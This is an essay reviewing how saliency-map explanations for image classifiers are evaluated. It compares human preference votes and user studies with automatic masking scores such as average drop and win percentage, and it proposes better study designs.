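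Even a well-trained network can rely on different parts of an image from the ones people look at. *Human Attention-Guided Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Computer Vision Models* (2023) compared automatic saliency maps with maps of where people looked. For image classification, the human maps were less faithful to the models. A method that drew maps to match people's expectations might therefore win votes while becoming less accurate about the network. But the human maps were highly faithful to models that detect and locate objects, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

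Showing people the classifier's mistakes would be an improvement, but the question they are asked also matters. *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Method* (2021) describes an experiment that included misclassified images. Participants saw maps for the predicted class and the correct class, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the explanations were justified. The average rating became the method's "reliability" score. People could rate a faithful map highly because it shows an understandable cause of the mistake, such as a second object in the picture. They could also rate a misleading map highly because it makes a bad prediction look reasonable, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

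### Votes and masking scores for SS-CAM

*SS-CAM*, by Wang and colleagues, reports a similar vote with more methods. SS-CAM is a version of Score-CAM that averages each feature map's weight over several noisy copies. The first variant adds noise to the feature map, and the second to the masked photograph. For 250 photographs from five classes, each of ten people without knowledge of the field chose which of six unlabelled maps best explained the object visually, or answered "not sure". The table compares these 2,500 votes with the average drops from the same paper.

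| Method | Share of votes | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| SS-CAM, second variant | 20.60% | 90.17% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 16.84% | 90.92% |
| Score-CAM | 14.92% | 90.07% |
| SS-CAM, first variant | 14.60% | 89.01% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 14.44% | 89.76% |
| Grad-CAM | 9.76% | 89.69% |
| Not sure | 8.84% | |

The second variant of SS-CAM got more than twice as many votes as Grad-CAM, although its average drop was slightly worse. The two methods with the worst average drops got the most votes.

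The results show that a method can have a large lead in votes without any lead in average drop. They don't establish that people prefer unfaithful maps. The average drops differ by less than two points, and all are close to 90%, which suggests a problem with the masking. The vote and the masking test also used different maps. Wang and colleagues used 35 noisy copies for the vote and 10 for the masking test, with a different set of photographs for each.

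The second variant also had a slightly lower win rate against Score-CAM than the first did (47.8% compared with 49.8%), even though people chose it more often than the first variant or Score-CAM (515 votes, compared with 365 and 373).

Wang and colleagues conclude that the votes show a "clear superiority in terms of human trust". Yet the second variant got just over one in five votes, and an even split among the seven possible answers would have given it 14.3%. Score-CAM and the two variants built on it got half of all the votes between them and may have taken votes from one another, so a direct contest between any two methods could have a different result.

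Wang and colleagues improved on the Grad-CAM++ study by choosing the five classes at random. VGG-16 gets about 30% of ImageNet validation images wrong, so their 250 photographs probably included many more mistakes than the Grad-CAM++ study's did. The paper reports only combined vote totals, so readers can't compare the votes on correct and incorrect predictions.

### What a preference is good for

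A preference vote is good evidence of which map people find clearer or more closely matched to the object. This matters because people can't learn much from a map they can't read. If two methods are equally faithful, it is sensible to choose the one users prefer. Miller also considers people's stated trust important alongside their behaviour, because an explanation that led people to rely on a system they felt they couldn't trust would be poorly designed.

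Some of a map's popularity may come from how it is drawn. *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024) is a user study of how people judge whether a map lines up with an object. Their judgements depended on whether the map was drawn as a heat map, contours or an all-or-nothing mask. People were also more likely to say a map lined up with the object if most of its values were close to either the minimum or the maximum.

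This could have helped Grad-CAM++ in its vote, because its maps stay bright over more of the object than Grad-CAM's do. Someone choosing the map that best described a snake might reasonably prefer one that kept the whole snake bright. That is an advantage if the aim is to show people where the snake is, but it isn't evidence that the network used the whole snake.

Redrawing both methods' maps with the same distribution of brightness before the vote would help separate the effect of which pixels a method ranks highly from the effect of how quickly its maps fade. If Grad-CAM++ still won, people would be responding at least partly to its ranking of pixels.

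### Asking which model is more reliable

In the human study for the original Grad-CAM work, Selvaraju and colleagues asked a better question by having people compare two classifiers rather than two explanation methods. The classifiers were AlexNet and VGG-16, both adapted to the PASCAL VOC photographs. VGG-16 was more accurate, with a mean average precision of 79.09 against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers kept only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so people could not tell from the predictions which network was better.

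Fifty-four crowd workers took part. For each photograph, they saw the predicted class and one map from each network. They rated the networks' relative reliability from −2 to +2, where a positive score meant that VGG-16 seemed more reliable. The researchers varied which network came first.

The study compared two ways of drawing the maps. Guided Backpropagation traces the prediction back to individual pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map. The average rating was +1.00 ("slightly more reliable") with Guided Backpropagation and +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM. People could identify the better network with both methods, and somewhat more clearly with Guided Grad-CAM.

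This is closer to a test of warranted trust because the researchers knew which classifier was more reliable. A method could score well only if people's ratings favoured the more accurate network. The Grad-CAM++ study had no equivalent right answer. Jacovi and colleagues recommend a similar comparison, in which researchers measure trust, change the model's actual reliability and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it is warranted.

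Selvaraju and colleagues ran another test with a right answer, using photographs that contained two kinds of object. Workers saw a map for one of the two classes and had to identify the class. They were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with Guided Backpropagation, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The test measures whether a map distinguishes between classes, so the result is evidence that people can get information from the map, but not that they should trust the network.

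People in the reliability study saw only correct predictions, so it doesn't show whether they could spot a mistake. They also didn't have to rely on either network or risk anything by choosing the wrong one. And with only two networks, they could have reached the right answer for a bad reason. If VGG-16's maps looked tidier, people might have rated it higher without learning anything about how it worked. The same habit would mislead them if a less accurate network had the tidier maps.

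A more recent experiment, in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), suggests that this can happen. In it, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw maps from three versions of a network and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." The first version had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to fool the network. The third had adversarial training and also smoothed its feature maps. The test images came from CIFAR-10 and a collection of clothing pictures. The accuracies below are for CIFAR-10, and the clothing pictures show a similar pattern.

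| Training | Trust rating | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on images altered to fool the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.02 | 90.9% | 4.8% |
| Adversarial | 3.08 | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Adversarial, with smoothing | 3.14 | 80.8% | 53.9% |

The paper doesn't compare the trust ratings with accuracy, but the network that was most accurate on ordinary images got the lowest ratings. The students often described its maps as "too noisy" and praised the smoothed maps for matching the object. On altered images, the ratings and accuracies mostly agree. Whether the students' trust was justified therefore depends on what they were trusting the network to do, which the statement didn't specify. Jacovi and colleagues insist on specifying this for the same reason.

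Miller describes a design that would fix most of these problems. Participants first see two systems at work, along with explanations of their decisions. The researchers know that one system is more reliable, perhaps because they have added random errors to the other. Participants then choose which system should handle each new task, without seeing its answer, and earn a small bonus when the task goes well. Each group sees a different kind of explanation, and the best kind is the one that most often leads people to choose the more reliable system. For saliency maps, the two systems could again be AlexNet and VGG-16, as long as the examples included their mistakes.

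## Whether better-scoring maps help people judge a model

Miller's design measures an explanation by what people get right with its help. Several experiments have tested saliency maps this way, usually with a simpler task than choosing between two systems. Participants predict what a classifier will output for a new image, or decide whether its prediction is correct. Both tasks have a right answer, so researchers can compare the accuracy of people who saw maps with that of people who didn't. A few experiments also tested whether maps with better automatic scores helped people more.

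### Predicting what the classifier will do

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest of these experiments, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person worked on one problem with two classes and went through three rounds. In each round, they studied five images with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, saliency maps. They then predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without maps. Hiding the maps at this stage matters because a map could give away the answer. If a method always highlighted the left side for one class and the right side for the other, people could predict perfectly without learning how the classifier worked.

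There were three problems:

- *Huskies and wolves.* The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and was wrong on half of the images shown.
- *Leaves.* The leaves came from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape.
- *Foxes.* A ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of its predictions were wrong.

Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by the accuracy of a group that saw no maps, so a score above 1 means the maps helped. Another group saw maps that were made without the classifier and showed whatever stood out in the image. Each group had about 30 people.

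| Maps shown | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

On the huskies and wolves, people predicted the model's output correctly 61.6% of the time without maps and 82.5% with Grad-CAM, averaged over the three rounds. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. On the leaves, only plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly. No method helped on the foxes.

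Colin and colleagues think the maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions a network uses but not what it detects there. A map can show that the network uses the ears, for example, but not whether it detects pointed ears or narrow ones. The researchers found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible, but all the fox results come from a single pair of classes, so it needs testing on more pairs.

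They also computed deletion scores for the same methods. Better scores were only weakly related to usefulness, and possibly negatively. The methods that helped least with the huskies and leaves had some of the best deletion scores.

Average drop and the two counts may not have the same problem as deletion. Deletion and average drop ranked methods very differently in Vandersmissen and Oramas's results, so a score that conflicts with deletion might agree with people. In those results, Grad-CAM, the most useful method on the huskies, did well on average drop, but Occlusion, the second most useful, did badly. The two experiments also used different networks and images, so they can't settle the question.

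The ranking of the methods changed from one problem to the next, which makes it hard to name a single best method. An automatic score could change along with the ranking, because each problem had its own classifier and images. But the score wouldn't take into account whether people were looking for a bias or trying to learn an unfamiliar distinction.

### A small gain, mostly on errors

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) gave a similar task to 64 people with a technical background. A VGG-16 network labelled the objects in photographs, and participants predicted whether it would recognise the cat or horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar examples, half of which the network had got right. Half the participants saw saliency maps for the examples. Everyone earned an extra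 50p for each correct answer.

Participants were right 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one correct answer per person over 14 photographs.

Participants predicted the network's performance much more accurately on photographs it got right than on those it got wrong. Across all participants, accuracy was 79.4% when the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% when it missed one. Participants seem to have started with too much faith in the network, since they predicted it would be right in 67.3% of their answers, although it was right on only 6 of the 14 photographs.

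The paper's conclusion gives slightly higher accuracies for the network's errors, 49.2% for false reports and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the people who saw maps. If so, they must have been about 79.6% accurate on the photographs the network got right, almost the same as all participants. Nearly all of the gain would then have come from the network's errors, although people still did worse than chance on those. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design can't support firm conclusions about particular kinds of outcome, partly because it had no photographs in which the network correctly reported that the animal was absent.

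The maps improved people's predictions a little, but self-rated confidence was much the same in all groups, typically "slightly confident". A study that measured only confidence would have missed the improvement.

The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. With maps, 83.9% of these were features a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% without maps. Participants with maps paid less attention to general properties such as colour and lighting. That could be a disadvantage if the network's errors depend on lighting, which a saliency map can't highlight.

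### Deciding whether a prediction is right

Predicting a classifier's output helps people who are checking or repairing it, but most users need to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well people make this decision with 320 people recruited online. Participants saw a photograph, a ResNet-34's label for it and the model's confidence in that label, then said whether the label was correct. About half judged general ImageNet photographs and the rest judged dog breeds.

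Some participants saw nothing else. Others also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation, a map made without the classifier that showed the most noticeable object, or the three most similar training photographs from the predicted class. A third of the labels were correct, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes on images that the researchers had altered slightly to fool the network.

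| Shown in addition to the label and confidence | ImageNet accuracy | Dog breed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map made without the classifier | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

None of the differences between the three kinds of map on ImageNet was statistically significant. On the dog images, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation than with no explanation.

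This result is especially relevant to the masking scores because Extremal Perturbation searches for a small set of pixels that makes the network as confident as possible. Like Opti-CAM, it optimizes nearly the same thing that average drop and confidence increase measure. If keeping confidence high were enough to make a map useful, Extremal Perturbation should have done well in both tests. This is the closest these experiments come to testing the masking scores on people, but one method can't prove the general point, and Nguyen and colleagues didn't calculate masking scores for Extremal Perturbation's maps.

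The results change when errors are as common as they are in practice. For unaltered ImageNet photographs, Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results by how often each kind of case occurs. Accepting every label above a certain confidence would have been right 80.79% of the time. People who saw the label and confidence reached 84.79%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.77%. But the maps made without the classifier helped about as much, so at least some of the improvement can't have come from information about the network. People who saw those maps also tended to reject more labels, which helps whenever the label is wrong.

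With the same weighting, the confidence rule was right 81.14% of the time on dogs. People did worse than the rule with or without a heat map, but those shown the three training photographs did best, at 82.88%. The same photographs had lowered accuracy in the artificial mix. An explanation can therefore help or harm depending on how often the classifier is wrong and in what ways.

### Belief in wrong predictions

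The altered dog photographs gave some direct evidence that explanations can make people believe a wrong prediction. Participants who saw a heat map or training photographs tended to agree with the network's mistakes more often than those who saw only its confidence. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the heat maps often marked a broad part of the dog's body without singling out features that distinguish the breed.

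Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in more detail with *HIVE*, a set of tests for comparing different kinds of visual explanation. They used it in 19 studies of 50 people each. In one test, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and decided whether they believed the prediction. The class names were hidden so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew.

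Participants who saw Grad-CAM maps for photographs of birds believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%. The maps therefore did little to help people tell correct predictions from wrong ones, particularly for the birds, where the difference was only 5 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to trust even incorrect predictions. Participants did often believe the predictions, but the experiment doesn't show that the maps caused this. Some people may say yes to most predictions whatever they are shown, and there was no group without explanations to compare against. The class names were hidden, so such a group would have had nothing to judge.

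Another test avoids that tendency by showing participants four possible predictions for one image, each with its own map, and asking them to pick the correct one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM, people picked the right answer 71.2% of the time when the network had classified a bird correctly, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 51.2% and 30.0%. The maps helped people find the right answer mainly when the network had classified the image correctly.

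*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, where opinions can differ greatly. That paper studies a different kind of explanation, which compares parts of an image with training examples. The criticism applies somewhat to *HIVE*'s ratings of belief, but much less to the choice among four predictions, which is either right or wrong.

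### Which automatic scores the studies tested

All three studies that set automatic scores beside human results found little relationship, but they tested different scores:

| Study | Automatic scores | What people did | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin and colleagues | Deletion | Predicted the output | Weak, possibly negative |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three localisation scores | Judged whether a label was right | Correlations from −0.12 to 0.22 |
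| Kim and colleagues | Three localisation scores | Judged a prediction, or chose among four | None or close to none |

None of these studies tested win percentage, confidence increase or average drop, so the evidence against those scores as a guide to usefulness is indirect. Localisation is especially unlike those scores because it doesn't depend on how the classifier responds to a masked image.

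Nguyen and colleagues' correlations are also a weak test of localisation. They cover only photographs that the network classified correctly, so they can't show whether a well-placed map helps people catch mistakes. Some combinations of photograph and map had as few as two viewers, which means their accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Such rough measurements would make any real relationship look weaker.

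*How explainable AI affects human performance*, Romy Müller's review of 68 user studies, includes 14 that compared people's performance with automatic metrics. Müller writes that the two typically diverge, including when the metric is supposed to measure faithfulness to the model.

### When maps have helped

Müller's review also gives the best overall picture of whether saliency maps are useful, at least up to February 2024, when she searched the literature. Forty-seven of the studies compared showing people a map with showing them no explanation. Maps improved performance in 26 of these studies, made no difference in 33 and made it worse in 14. (The total exceeds 47 because one study can have different results for different conditions.) These counts don't reflect the size of the effects, and a benefit in a single condition counts as much as one throughout a study.

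How much maps helped depended most on the task. They helped most consistently when people were looking for a bias in the classifier, as in the husky experiment. In other studies, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased model for sale, although they did not reject it completely. Maps could also help people learn how a network separated two unfamiliar classes, but they rarely explained why it confused two similar ones.

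There was little convincing evidence that maps helped people classify the image itself, whether the images showed everyday objects, similar birds or medical scans. Some apparent successes came from comparing people with random guessing, which is very easy to beat. The exception was teaching, where people who saw maps while learning to tell similar categories apart did better when they were tested afterwards.

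The effect of the classifier's errors also depended on the task. Maps usually helped people with tasks about the classifier when it was wrong, but helped with tasks about the image only when it was right. Müller cites a study of doctors in which maps improved diagnosis when disease was present but led them to find disease in healthy patients. Maps can help by drawing attention to the right place, but they can also make a harmless spot look suspicious.

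In one study, people estimated ages from photographs of faces equally well with normal and distorted maps. If distorting a map doesn't affect how well people do a task, a higher win percentage is very unlikely to. Map quality may matter more when the task depends on location. In an experiment on visual quality control, people performed worse with misplaced highlights than with no highlights.

Müller did not exclude studies for poor methods, and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis, so the overall counts are rough. Her explanation of the counts is more persuasive. She argues that maps help when people need to know which part of an image the network relies on, but are of little use when people need to know what it has detected there. This also fits the difference between the huskies and the foxes.

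### What the masking scores have no term for

The formulas for average drop, confidence increase and win percentage don't include the user's task, so a win is counted the same way whether someone uses the map to find a biased background or to check a diagnosis.

Elisha and colleagues point out that people often want to know why a network chose one class over another, such as "husky" over "shih-tzu", while existing metrics mostly measure the evidence for a single class. A map that marks the whole dog can keep confidence in "husky" high and still be useless for that comparison. They propose metrics that track the gap between the two classes' probabilities as pixels are removed. These could measure whether a map shows why the network favored one class over the other, but not whether people understand the map.

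The scores also don't account for differences between viewers. Someone who knows dogs may notice that a map has missed the feature that separates two breeds, while a beginner may see only that it has marked a dog. People also bring expectations about the classifier, like the participants who greatly overestimated how often the VGG-16 network would be right. One suggestion in Müller's review is that maps help people realise that a network can fail on an image they find easy. If so, a map's value depends partly on how wrong the viewer's initial expectations were.

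The metrics also don't use the correct label, at least when Y and O refer to the predicted class. If a network labels a husky a wolf because of the snow, a map highlighting the snow can get a perfect score, but the score doesn't measure whether someone looking at the map would notice the mistake.

Finally, the scores don't include the cost of relying on a wrong answer. Accuracy in a human study can hide this cost too. Imagine a classifier that is right on 900 of 1,000 medical images, and a map that makes people more willing to accept its predictions:

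| | Without the map | With the map |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 765 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Right decisions overall | 82.5% | 89.5% |

The map raises accuracy by 7 percentage points. With it, people reject 90 fewer correct predictions but accept 20 more mistakes. If accepting a mistake is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting a correct prediction, people are better off without the map. The ratio could easily be higher when a rejection only means a second look by a doctor and an accepted mistake means a missed tumour.

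People may value explanations that do little to help them catch a model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this in a study where participants said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they preferred it to one with explanations. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones, although the explanations had done little to help participants catch mistakes.

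### The case for leaving people out

Domeniconi and colleagues argue against letting users decide which maps are faithful, because users may mark down a map that correctly shows a shortcut, such as the boat recogniser's reliance on water. Their example is a network that detects tumours in X-rays by looking for a small cross, because every training image with a tumour had one. User studies also make it hard to compare many methods fairly across different networks and data sets.

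*AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people may also accept a map that highlights an object the network didn't use, but it still considers human evaluation useful for debugging and for understanding the maps.

These objections are strong when people are asked which map looks right, but much weaker when they are asked to predict the classifier's output. Someone who saw the cross highlighted in several X-rays could predict that the network would report a tumour whenever a cross was present. The faithful map would therefore help people predict the output better than a map that highlighted the tumours, even if everyone disliked the faithful one. The husky experiment worked in much the same way, because its maps revealed that the classifier used the background.

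But even a prediction task can't replace a test of faithfulness. A map could mark exactly the pixels that the network used to tell two foxes apart and still not help anyone see the difference. Better decisions also don't show that a map is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued. For example, maps made without the classifier helped people judge ImageNet labels.

It makes sense to start with automatic tests, which can cheaply check thousands of images and reject methods that misrepresent the network. The remaining methods can then be tested with people doing the job the maps are meant for. For comparison, one group should see no map and another should see a map made without the classifier. Results should be reported separately for correct and wrong predictions, so that a rise in accuracy can't hide a rise in wrong predictions that people accept. These studies can be inexpensive. Colin and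 colleagues put the cost at about $50 per method for each problem, and one of the Grad-CAM studies by Kim and colleagues cost $70. Most of the work is in designing the task, and tests with doctors or other specialists would cost more.

The same kind of study could test win percentage directly. Researchers would draw two methods' maps for each training image and record which map kept more of the classifier's confidence. One group of participants would learn from the winning maps and another from the losing ones, and both would predict the classifier's output on the same new images. If the two groups did equally well, a higher win percentage would have no practical value for that task.
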